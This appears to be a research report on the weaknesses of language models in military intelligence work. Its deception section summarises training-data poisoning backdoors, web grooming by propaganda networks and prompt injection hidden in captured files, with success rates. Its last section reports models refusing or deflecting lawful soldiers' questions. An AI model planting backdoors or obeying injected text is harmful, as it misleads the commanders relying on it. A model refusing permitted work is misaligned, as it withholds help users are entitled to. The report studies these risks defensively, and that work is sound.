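The Maduro denials were partly a failure to search the web. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) notes that the version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024 but could search. When CJR's researchers asked the same question two days after the raid, ChatGPT searched and answered correctly. Searching takes time and computing power, so companies use software to select the questions that need it. A Perplexity spokesman told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", a label that can reduce the computing power used for an answer. A military tool could search on every question, as She and colleagues recommended for specialist medical questions.

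But a search can find only what someone has recorded, and it may return an old record instead of the new one. Two reports that place the same battalion in different villages share nearly all their words, so software that looks for similar text will rank them about equally. *HoH* (2025) tested how search models handle outdated information. The models returned outdated passages more than half the time, and these passages harmed the answers far more than irrelevant ones did.

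Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured how often outdated documents lead models to wrong answers. They collected 317 cases in which official medical advice, law, software instructions or online platforms' policies had changed. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly without a document, then gave it one that had once been right. On the medical questions, the outdated documents turned 30% of a small Llama model's correct answers into wrong ones, and 37% of a small Qwen model's. When the models were also instructed to follow the document over prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%.

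Larger models were not reliably safer. With the same instruction, Llama 3.1 70B lost 91% of its correct medical answers but only 17% of its correct software answers. GPT-5.5 gave the current advice in 83 medical cases, but in 74 of them it no longer did so after being given one outdated document. Up-to-date documents corrected 97–100% of the wrong answers that open models gave without help, so the models could use documents well but did not distinguish current ones from old ones.

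A military buyer can instruct a model to follow the documents it is given, which helps it accept news from after its training cutoff but also makes it accept expired records. Telling the model to rely on its own knowledge instead would keep it from accepting some expired records, but in a war that knowledge is usually older than the documents.

### Unit locations and buildings

An order of battle lists an enemy's units with their structure, strength, commanders and locations. These facts go out of date at very different speeds. If changes happen at random times but at a steady average rate, then

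chance that a record is still right = e^(−age / average time between changes)

The table applies this formula to three invented examples.

| Record | Average time between changes | One day old | One week old | Five years old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of an artillery battery | 2 days | 61% | 3% | 0% |
| Location of a brigade headquarters | 30 days | 97% | 79% | 0% |
| Use of a building | 20 years | Over 99% | Over 99% | 78% |

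Staff expect an artillery battery to move, so they are likely to look for a newer sighting. In this example, about 220 of 1,000 five-year-old building records would be wrong, even though such records seem safe to use for years. Nobody has to tell the enemy when a barracks office becomes a clinic. If the database is out of date, as it was for the school in Minab, a model that copies the record accurately will repeat the error in a fluent summary that looks current.

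A recent document can also contain old facts. A target folder printed this morning may repeat a database entry from last year, which may be based on a satellite image from the year before. Software that prefers recent documents would rank this folder above a clear sighting from last week. Each fact therefore needs the date when someone last observed it, as well as the document's date.

### Checks and their measured effects

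Giving a model the dates of a document and a question does little to stop it from relying on outdated advice. Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same dated document twice and changed only the date of the question, so that the document was valid the first time and outdated the second. Of 50 answers that should have changed, Qwen2.5 72B changed 6 and Llama 3.1 70B changed 7. If the prompt also stated when the old advice stopped applying, Qwen changed all 50 and Llama changed 47 to 50, depending on the format. Models with seven or eight billion parameters improved much less, so the remedy may not work well with models small enough to run on a laptop.

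A military database could give each record an expiry date. In the invented examples, to keep the chance that a record is right above 90%, the battery's position would have to expire after about five hours, the headquarters' location after three days and the building's use after two years. These limits are estimates, whereas Ahmed and colleagues used official dates of change, so someone would need to test whether models follow a label such as "unconfirmed after 8 December" as reliably as an official date.

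Ranking newer documents higher has a smaller effect. When the dates were accurate, the share of correct answers that outdated documents overturned fell by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The ranking did little when dates were missing and could favour the outdated document when they were wrong.

Asking a model whether a document is still current is not a reliable check either. Ahmed and colleagues gave the models the relevant dates and asked them to label 87 outdated medical recommendations and their 87 replacements. Llama labelled every outdated recommendation as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the current ones. Qwen mostly answered that it was uncertain about the outdated ones.

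None of these experiments measured whether answers become more accurate when a user asks the model to date each claim or to find the newest source. Dates would at least let a reader notice that the description of a trial as "under way" comes from a 2006 article. The newest source is not always the best, because first reports from a battle or disaster are often wrong. In the EBU study, 47% of answers about the death toll of the 2025 Myanmar earthquake had significant problems, not counting poor sourcing. An enemy can also plant a false document that is newer than any genuine one.

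## Errors over large document sets

A model can also make errors with up-to-date documents when there are hundreds of them. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists that model's context window as a million tokens, or about 1,500 A4 pages, so 200 two-page reports would fill only about a quarter of it. The best models of late 2026 can find a particular passage in an input of that size almost every time. They are less reliable when an answer depends on many passages, as an intelligence summary often does.

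### How a model reads a long input

Most language models use a mechanism called attention. For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value, which are all lists of numbers. To process one token, it compares that token's query with the key of every earlier token:

score of token *i* = (query · key of token *i*) / √*d*

weight of token *i* = e^(score of *i*) / Σ e^(score of *j*)

Here *d* is the length of the lists, and the sum covers all the tokens that the model can attend to. The model then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results.

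The attention weights always add up to 1, so irrelevant tokens take weight away from relevant ones. Suppose the only relevant token scores 8 higher than every other token. Among 1,000 irrelevant tokens it gets 75% of the weight, but among 100,000 it gets only 3%. If training widens the gap in scores to 15, the token gets 97% even among 100,000. A large context window therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will use all of a long input well. Real models make many such comparisons in parallel and repeat them over dozens of layers, so this example shows only why length can matter.

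Wrong passages that resemble the right one are a bigger problem than random passages, because their keys also match the query. *UNREAL* (2026) tested this by keeping the right passage in the input and adding wrong ones. Wrong passages returned by a search lowered the score more than the same number of random passages, and the difference grew as more were added. The same problem can arise with intelligence files on one militia, which consist largely of similar passages.

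The position of information in the input can matter too. "Lost in the Middle" (Liu et al., 2023) showed that the models of that time often missed information in the middle of a long input. A year later, the RULER tests found that most models could use no more than about half of their advertised context window, according to *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker et al., 2026). Neither result still holds for the leading models.

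### From one planted sentence to many documents

Greg Kamradt devised the first popular test in 2023. It hid one sentence in a long text and asked the model about it. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) points out that the sentence was easy to find because it was unrelated to the text around it. According to *VTCBench* (2025), later tests hid more sentences, added distracting ones and included facts that the model had to link. RULER is one of these later tests, and leading models now get nearly all of it right.

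NoLiMa made the search harder by removing words shared by the question and the hidden sentence. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the hidden sentence is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is who has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden. It faces the same difficulty when an analyst asks which units are east of a river and the report gives only the village where a unit spent the night.

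In OpenAI's MRCR test, a long conversation contains eight nearly identical requests, and the model has to give the reply to one of them, such as the third. GraphWalks fills the context window with a list of links between coded points, like a list of who phoned whom. The model has to name every point that links directly to a given point, or every point a certain number of steps from it. The table combines MRCR results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* with GraphWalks results that Anthropic published in June 2026.

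| Task | Model | Shorter input | Longer input |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of eight similar requests (256,000–512,000 tokens, then up to a million) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| The same | GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 96.3% |
| Direct links (256,000 tokens, then a million) | GPT-5.5 | 90.1 | 58.5 |
| The same | Claude Mythos 5 | 99.96 | 97.5 |
| Points several steps away (256,000 tokens, then a million) | GPT-5.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 |
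| The same | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |

The GraphWalks scores fall if a model leaves out correct points or adds wrong ones. The longer lists also contain more links, so length alone does not explain the drop in scores.

The newest models from different companies are hard to compare because OpenAI's table has no MRCR scores for Claude or Gemini, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 replaced GraphWalks with a programming test. A company's cheaper models can also be much worse than its flagship. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna scored 41.3% on MRCR, less than half of Sol's score.

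Models still struggle with tasks that need the whole input. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that leading models still score well below perfect on OOLONG, a benchmark that tests whether they can compute totals across many short items joined into one input. An analyst needs this kind of total to find out how many separate sources support a claim. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on some simpler tasks with inputs of about 128,000 tokens, but every model's score collapsed as the tasks became harder.

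Following a long set of rules is harder still. In *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 completed about 22% of tasks without breaking a rule. Letting a model reason for longer helped when it had failed to draw a conclusion, but not when it had missed a passage. Longer reasoning sometimes led a model to abandon a correct conclusion.

### What length costs when the task stays the same

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the facts for a problem at the start of the input, the question at the end and irrelevant essays in between. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the facts and the question word for word in 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, as many as with short inputs, but its accuracy on the problems fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the researchers blocked the model from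 attending to the irrelevant text, so distraction cannot be the whole explanation.

Adding 30,000 blank spaces to the prompt affected commercial models very differently. GPT-4o lost 7 percentage points on school mathematics and 1 point on multiple-choice questions. Gemini gained 6 points on the mathematics. Claude 3.5 fell 68 points to about 15% on the multiple-choice questions. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so Claude was probably failing to give usable answers rather than choosing wrong ones. All these models are at least two years old.

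Accuracy falls more when a question shares no words with the passage that answers it, at least for small models. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's score on NoLiMa, a benchmark of such questions, fell from 36.7% with 4,000 tokens of text to 17.2% with 32,000, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. A small model running on a unit's laptop is therefore unlikely to search a long file reliably.

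Qin and colleagues found much smaller effects in 2026 models. They collected 6,550 questions with inputs of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two open models. They also measured how scattered the evidence was:

dispersion = irrelevant text between the first and last pieces of evidence / all irrelevant text

If an answer depends on reports 12 and 163 in a set of 200 equally long ones, the dispersion is 0.76, because 150 of the 198 irrelevant reports lie between them. The dispersion would be zero for reports 12 and 13, which are adjacent.

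For the same kind of task, predicted scores were on average 1.7 points lower for fairly long inputs than for fairly short ones. The loss was 2.0 points when the evidence was widely scattered and 1.1 points when it was close together. That difference of less than one point is modest, though Qin and colleagues call the decline for scattered evidence sharp. They compared different questions instead of lengthening the same ones, so other differences between the questions may have affected the result. The kind of question mattered more than length, as questions that needed a lot of scattered evidence scored 6.5 points lower than questions that needed a little evidence from one place.

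### 200 reports, one correction and one informant

Suppose an analyst gives a model 200 reports and asks what a militia keeps in a warehouse. In report 12, an informant says the warehouse holds rockets. Reports 31, 58, 90 and 117, from other agencies and allied services, repeat the claim and credit it to "a reliable contact" or "partner reporting", but all four rely on the same informant. The only line on the subject in report 163 reads, "Ref report 12, source now unsure what was in the crates."

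A model could easily write that five reports from several agencies place rockets in the warehouse. That summary would be badly misleading, even though each part of it matches the documents and a reviewer checking for hallucinations would find none.

Bayes' rule shows how large the error is. For example, the chance of rockets might be 20% before any reports arrive, and a source might be three times as likely to report rockets when they are present as when they are absent.

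| How the reader counts the evidence | Chance of rockets |
|---|---|
| Five independent sources | 98% |
| One source, correction missed | 43% |
| One source who has withdrawn the claim | 20% |

In this case, the model harms the commander more by counting the repeats as independent sources than by missing the correction.

The correction is easy to miss because it is short, appears only once and never mentions rockets or the warehouse. The model has to connect it to report 12, about 150 reports earlier, as in a NoLiMa question with scattered evidence. The legal research tool made a similar mistake when it cited an overturned case, even though its documents were far better organised.

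None of the long-input tests above measures how often a model omits a correction or counts one source several times. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) comes close. It plants pairs of sentences, some of which contradict general knowledge, and requires the model to cite the ones it used. The military could adapt this test by planting a report, its withdrawal and a few repeats in a set of real files, then counting how many summaries both reflect the withdrawal and treat the repeats as one source.

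Ordinary software can prevent some of these errors. If every report has a number, a program can attach the correction to each later report that refers to report 12 before the model reads anything. If every report also carries a code for its original source, the program can count sources instead of reports. Counting sources is harder in practice because agencies protect informants by hiding their identities, sometimes even from other agencies.

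### Ways of dividing the documents

*Retrieval.* Giving the model only selected passages shortens the input, and in *UNREAL* every amount of selected text gave better results than the full input. But the model cannot use what the search misses. A search for "rockets in the warehouse" would probably return all five reports that make the claim and leave out the correction. The risk of a miss grows when an answer needs several documents. Du and colleagues suggest keeping the full input and having the model copy out the relevant passages, then answer from the copy. This raised GPT-4o's scores on RULER by up to 4%.

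*Summaries of summaries.* A model can summarise 10 batches of 20 reports each and then summarise the 10 results. In the example, the five reports fall into five different batches, so half of the batch summaries would mention rockets and look like separate findings. Report 163 is in the ninth batch and the report it corrects is in the first, so the model summarising the ninth batch would have only a remark about some crates, which it could reasonably leave out.

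Something similar happens during long tasks. When the model's context window fills up, the software replaces earlier work with a summary, a step called compaction. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can lose details, such as why an earlier fix failed. In OpenAI's programming tool, GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes and search its earlier work. This would help in the warehouse case only if something prompted the model to search for corrections.

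In Anthropic's June tests, a group of agents answered 93.3% of hard web research questions correctly, compared with 88.0% for a single agent. Groups also work faster, though they use more tokens. In a later programming test, five agents reached one intermediate score in half the time a single agent needed. But in one of Anthropic's two designs, the helper agents see only the lead agent's instructions, not the original task. A helper told to list weapons sites in reports 161 to 200 would have no reason to mention the crates.

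Agents can also lose information when they combine their results. *Trained Agentic Context Management* describes a model that divides long documents among agents, each limited to 8,000 tokens. The way it combined their results made it worse at finding the most common words in longer documents, where filler spread those words more thinly. A pattern that is weak in every batch but strong overall, such as a vehicle that appears once in each of ten batches, is easy to lose this way.

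A leading model should probably read a set of 200 reports all at once, after software has linked the corrections and marked the shared sources. Tens of thousands of reports will not fit in any current context window, so the military has to divide them. It should group them by subject or source rather than by date, so that a claim, its repeats and its correction are more likely to end up in the same group.

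### Human analysts make the same mistakes

Human reviewers counted one source twice before the Belgrade embassy bombing, when they confirmed the target's location against a database entry with the same error. US agencies made the same mistake on a larger scale before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Their claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons rested almost entirely on one informant, code-named Curveball, whose story had reached them in nearly 100 reports. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that another informant's claims had appeared in a national intelligence estimate in October 2002, even though the Defense Intelligence Agency had warned in May that he was a fabricator.

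These cases do not give an error rate, but lack of time alone makes omissions likely. A person who spends two minutes on each page needs more than 13 hours to read 200 two-page reports. Analysts divide the set among colleagues, read selected reports or rely on earlier summaries, and any of these shortcuts can leave an analyst with a report but not its correction.

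## Deliberate deception by an adversary

One fabricator misled several US agencies about Iraq's laboratories. A hostile intelligence service can supply many false sources at once and choose what its opponent gets wrong. Wirtz, in *Strategic Denial and Deception*, defines denial as blocking information that would help an opponent learn the truth, and deception as making the opponent believe something false. A militia practises denial when it moves its rockets only at night. It adds deception by parking empty launchers beside a different warehouse and having a member mention them on a phone it knows the army is tapping. The two work best together, because a false story is easier to believe when the evidence against it is missing.

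### How deception differs from unfamiliar data

An enemy who controls part of a model's input can steer its errors, for example to send bombs to an empty warehouse or a hospital, and can repeat any trick that works. Errors caused by static, dialects and outdated files, by contrast, are unplanned and help neither side in particular.

If P(x) is how often an input *x* occurs and e(x) is the chance that the model gets it wrong, then

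average error rate = Σ P(x) × e(x)

error rate under deception = the largest e(x) among the inputs the enemy can produce

Suppose a model misreads 2% of intercepted calls overall, but 90% of the calls that contain a certain idiom, which occurs in one call in 1,000. The idiom adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the overall error rate, so an ordinary test would hardly reveal the weakness. An enemy who discovers it can use the idiom in every call that matters. Such weaknesses are easier to find in commercial models because anyone can buy access to ChatGPT or Grok and experiment, though the military's versions may behave somewhat differently.

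### False material in training data

Khlaaf and colleagues had raised the risk that an attacker could plant text in a model's training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much text this would take. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data to create a backdoor, a hidden response to a certain phrase. The models were meant to write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise.

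The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many as the 250 documents contained.

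However, gibberish is easy to notice, and an enemy would want believable false answers. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. In a related experiment, further training on clean text weakened a backdoor that made a model switch to German. The study supports Khlaaf's concern about untraceable training data, because a test that never uses the trigger phrase would miss the backdoor. It does not show that 250 web pages could make ChatGPT give the wrong location for a brigade.

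Changing what a model says about a subject is a different task because the false text has to compete with true text. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in a large public training collection matched media coordinated by the Chinese state. After they trained the open model Llama 2 13B further on as few as 6,400 such documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time.

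Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated parts of the work on newer models and found that they completed state-media phrases from memory far more often than older ones. In an audit of GPT-5.5 covering 38 countries, according to Good Authority, the less open a country's media, the more the answers in its own language favoured those in power, compared with answers in English. An analyst who asks about a hostile government in that government's language may therefore get a more favourable answer than one who asks in English. But these studies measured favourable opinions, not false claims about troops or weapons.

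### False documents in a searched collection

Miller points out in *AI Manipulation* that planting a document where a model will search works immediately and leaves the model unchanged. Researchers at Cornell Tech found that AI research agents often rely on a handful of Reddit and Wikipedia pages for a whole topic. Adding as few as 13 words to one page made the agents recommend products that don't exist, Indicator reports.

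Secret databases are harder to reach, but an enemy can get false statements into one without breaking in. It can plant them in tapped calls, captured notebooks or a double agent's reports, and the military's own collectors will file them.

Most public evidence comes from influence campaigns. The Pravda network, a group of over 190 pro-Russian websites, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to influence language models more than human readers, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). In a March 2025 study, first reported in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the ratings company NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. A month later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* tested four chatbots and found that they did so in 5% of answers.

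Later studies used different claims and defined failure differently. Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reports that the British think tank Demos tested chatbots on claims from a sanctioned Russian front that poses as a human rights group. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test using recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. NewsGuard also tested Chinese chatbots, according to Mediaweek's *Chinese AI chatbots push pro-China propaganda to Western users* (2026).

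| Study | Systems | What counted as failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 leading chatbots | Repeating a Pravda network claim | 33% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 4 leading chatbots | Supporting a false claim | 5% |
| Demos, published July 2026 | 5 models from Western companies | Endorsing the front's claims or treating them as a legitimate part of the debate | 17% |
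| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 6 popular chatbots | Not clearly debunking the claim | About 25% |
| NewsGuard, August 2026 | 7 Chinese chatbots | Not debunking a pro-China claim | 53% |

The gap between 33% and 5% is partly due to different methods. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticises NewsGuard for using obscure questions and for counting some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. The paper's own 416 answers came from only 13 questions. Chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 of these answers, almost always when a narrow question closely matched a Pravda story. The paper concludes that the main cause is "data voids", meaning subjects that reliable sources hardly cover, and finds little evidence that the network had changed the models.

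That conclusion is reassuring for people who ask chatbots about the news, but not for intelligence staff, whose questions about a single warehouse or battalion nearly always fall into a data void. The claims in these studies also had published rebuttals or at least a well-known origin, whereas nobody has fact-checked a new military deception.

The companies objected to the Demos study. OpenAI said the model tested, GPT-4.1 Mini, had been retired and was available only to developers, and Mistral said its finished product, unlike its raw models, checks context. These objections are fair for ordinary users, but a military contractor may well build its system on a developer version and would then have to add such checks itself.

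flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG* accepts that the models played along about one time in six, but argues that Demos did not show that Russia had designed the sites to fool AI. There is better evidence of intent for another Russian organisation, the Social Design Agency. Bloomberg obtained 73 of its internal documents, which describe plans for websites meant to influence search engines and chatbots, including about 200,000 pages aimed at Germany (InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026)). A hosting company blocked at least three of the agency's imitations of Wikipedia.

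### Text that a model reads as an instruction

A language model receives the user's request and the documents as one sequence of tokens, so it can treat a sentence in a document as a request from the user. An adversary can exploit this by planting instructions in a document, an attack called prompt injection. For example, text in a captured file could lead a model to leave a location out of its summary. Keeping the model on a secret network does not prevent this, because the enemy's text enters the network with the intelligence.

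Current models resist most attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat, but on 3.77% of those hidden in outside content. An enemy can try many times. If each planted document had a 3.77% chance of success and the results were independent, 50 documents would give an 85% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9623⁵⁰).

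How often attacks succeed depends heavily on the software around the model. VentureBeat reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 as an agent using a web browser, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time without extra safeguards and 0.5% with them. A military should therefore find out whether the safeguards come with the model it buys. The two companies used different attacks, so their figures do not show which model is safer. The programmer Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts to hijack an assistant failed. He still advises against using such a system where an attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

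### Are models easier to deceive than analysts?

No public test appears to have given the same planted reports to models and to intelligence staff. People are easily deceived. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the double agent Juan Pujol sent Germany reports from 27 imaginary sub-agents, which helped persuade German commanders that the main attack would come near Calais. Bruce (2020), in a history of US efforts against deception, quotes the warning specialist Cynthia Grabo's view that the most experienced analysts "on occasion may be as vulnerable as the novice". *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people, whatever their background, could not tell machine-written reports on computer attacks from real ones.

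*Weighing sources.* Models take account of who made a claim. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two conflicting descriptions of an invented person, place or thing, each credited to an invented source. The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. This is a sensible starting point, but an enemy can imitate a trusted source. Lawfare reported that in 2024 leading chatbots repeated claims from a Russian operation about 32% of the time, having failed to recognise sites such as the "Boston Times" as propaganda. In the NPR test, Meta AI credited a false story to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and mentioned a lack of official confirmation only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

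*Repetition.* Schuster and colleagues then gave models conflicting descriptions from a government agency and social media users. When the same user's description appeared twice, all 13 models switched from the agency's version to the user's. When the description appeared only once but was attributed to two users, the models stayed with the agency. The models thus responded mainly to repeated text, though the number of separate sources should have mattered more. People also tend to believe what they hear repeatedly, but an analyst can learn to check whether two reports have the same origin. The tested models were all open and had to choose an answer without reasoning first, so a leading commercial model might do better.

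*Reliance on a single model.* A model that is harder to fool than any single analyst can still make the whole organisation easier to fool. Suppose a deception would fool each of ten analysts 70% of the time, independently. All ten would believe it only 3% of the time. If all ten rely on one model that the deception fools 20% of the time, they could all be wrong together 20% of the time. Real analysts read each other's reports, so their errors are not independent either. But in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, three of the four chatbots were very consistent, changing their verdict on a claim in only 3–4% of repeated trials. Chatbots from different companies also supported some of the same falsehoods, so adding a second company's model is only a partial remedy.

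*Noticing inconsistencies.* Models can also expose a deception that a hurried reader would miss. When researchers asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media rather than audited data. NewsGuard found that DeepSeek, when asked about the same petition in Mandarin, cited Russian state media to support a false figure. Mike Caulfield, an expert on online information, told NPR that chatbots had found him a rebuttal that existed only in Turkish. The chatbots in that test also failed less often than ordinary search engines, which failed when their first page of results contained only false information on the subject.

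These successes depend on true information being available. A model can compare a planted call with thousands of other reports, which no analyst has time to do, and may find that the speaker's phone was in another city. If the enemy has also practised denial well, there may be no report that contradicts the call. Even when reports contradict each other, a model may ignore one of them, as in the combat scenarios of Li and colleagues.

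### Defences and how far they have been tested

A record of where each document came from makes several defences possible. For example, *TildeOpen LLM* removed sanctioned websites and the Pravda network from its training data. This works only against known sites, and not every company does it. Reporters Without Borders found chatbots still passing on content from sanctioned Russian state outlets in September 2026 (Euronews, *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds*, 2026).

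Jia and colleagues tested a score that ranks documents by how well other documents support them, adjusted for each document's age and its author's record. On a public set of questions with planted false documents, the score raised accuracy by about 10–15%. In five small tests about hacker groups, the model answered correctly in four but gave no correct answer in the fifth, because the search had returned only planted documents. The tests assumed that the attacker did not know about the score. An attacker who knew about it could plant documents that support each other, and Katerina Sedova of the Atlantic Council says Russian operators already fill the web with material that links to itself. A genuine first report of a surprise attack would also score badly because nothing else supports it yet.

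In tests by Schuster and colleagues, telling a model to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Extra training combined with a similar instruction cut the effect of repetition by up to 79% in one small model, Gemma 3 4B. Removing exact duplicates would also have worked in that experiment, but it would not catch a lie that the enemy reworded for each source.

Requiring different types of source, such as a call, an image and a radar signal, is safer because the enemy then has to fake all of them consistently. Agreement between sources is weak evidence if one enemy might control them all. In the warehouse example, the chance of rockets is 20% before any reports arrive. Suppose an honest source reports rockets 60% of the time when they are there and 20% of the time when they are not, while an enemy in control makes all five sources report rockets whether or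 not there are any.

| Chance that the enemy controls all five sources | Chance of rockets after five matching reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 98% |
| 1% | 68% |
| 10% | 30% |

The arithmetic is standard, but no public experiment seems to have measured how well a rule about types of source protects a language model. It is also unclear whether analysts could apply the rule to a generated summary. US intelligence standards require that such summaries can be traced to their sources, and Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* lists how to verify this as an open research question.

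Deception exercises that include the model would fill much of this gap. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of the field, found no standard, repeatable tests against an adversary. The only measured hallucination rate it found for intelligence work with public sources, 4%, came from favourable conditions. In an exercise, one team would practise on the same model, then plant false reports among real ones. Analysts would work on some cases alone and on others with the model, so that the military could compare how often they were fooled with and without it.

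Some of the cases should contain no deception, because excessive suspicion also does harm. Suppose one report in 100 is planted, and a model flags 90% of planted reports and 5% of genuine ones. Among 10,000 reports, it would flag 90 planted ones and 495 genuine ones. If staff discarded everything it flagged, they would lose more than five genuine reports for every planted one they removed. An enemy could exploit this by making genuine reports look planted.

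## Refusals and evasive answers on military questions

Genuine intelligence is also wasted when a model declines to work on it. The model may refuse to answer on grounds of safety or policy, or deflect by replying without answering the question. Companies train their public models to avoid answering dangerous questions because anyone with an account might ask how to make a bomb. Soldiers ask similar questions for lawful reasons, and some models refuse nearly all of them.

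### How a model learns to decline

During fine-tuning, a company collects harmful requests and pairs each with a refusal. It mixes these with ordinary requests and helpful answers, and rewards the model for telling the two kinds of request apart. The model generalises from the examples, so it tends to refuse a new request that resembles the harmful ones.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) that OpenAI traditionally trained the models in ChatGPT to either comply fully or refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. But intent is hard to judge from text alone. A combat engineer and a new insurgent both need to know where insurgents hide roadside bombs. Refusals were rare in the ARMOR 2025 test, but Johns and colleagues found that terms like "engage" and "hostile intent" appeared to trigger some of them.

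The most detailed evidence on how refusals vary with wording comes from computer security. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live networks against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused, deflected or gave only vague help in 12.2% of cases. The rate was 30.5% for requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", 11.2% for requests without them, and 43.8% for requests about making a system harder to attack.

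Models refused requests more often when users stated a lawful purpose. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the user's defensive role, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Campbell and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to treat such statements as a sign of misuse because attackers make them too. This is reasonable on a public website, where a model cannot verify who the user is, but it is a nuisance on a military network, where users' identities have already been verified.

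With GPT-5, OpenAI began training models to judge the safety of the answer instead of the user's intent. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The person may be planning a celebration or building a bomb. A model trained this way can give general information and leave out dangerous detail. OpenAI reports that the method made its models both safer and more helpful than o3, which it had trained to refuse. But a soldier who needs the omitted detail still gets an evasive answer.

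### Refusal rates on soldiers' questions

FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, asked US Army veterans to write realistic, common questions that a model might classify as unsafe. The questions' main author had spent 20 years in the Special Forces. The researchers, who all work at EdgeRunner AI, put the 221 questions to 31 public models and three military ones. The table shows some of the results.

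| Model | Answered | Deflected | Refused | Blank reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 6.2% | 25.8% | 1.4% |
| EdgeRunner Medium (military) | 63.7% | 2.1% | 33.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 6.5% | 33.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 3.0% | 54.6% | 0% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 12.8% | 45.1% | 0% |
| MiniMax M2 | 8.7% | 21.3% | 69.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 0.6% | 95.2% | 0% |
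| EdgeRunner 20B (military) | 3.0% | 0.3% | 96.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 0.8% | 97.3% | 0.5% |

Of the public models, DeepSeek R1 had the highest answer rate and GPT-5 Nano the lowest. The older GPT-4.1 answered 12.5% of the questions, three times as many as GPT-5.2, so newer models did not always answer more. Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1% without reasoning but only 16.6% with it. Blank replies probably came from separate filters that run alongside a model. A supplier can remove these filters more easily than behaviour the model has learned.

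Training a model on military material does not necessarily make it answer more military questions. gpt-oss-20b refused 97.0% of the questions, and the military fine-tuning that turned it into EdgeRunner 20B lowered that by only 0.3 percentage points. FitzGerald and colleagues later altered EdgeRunner 20B to answer 69.5% of the questions with little loss of accuracy on military tasks, but raising the answer rate above 90% reduced accuracy much more.

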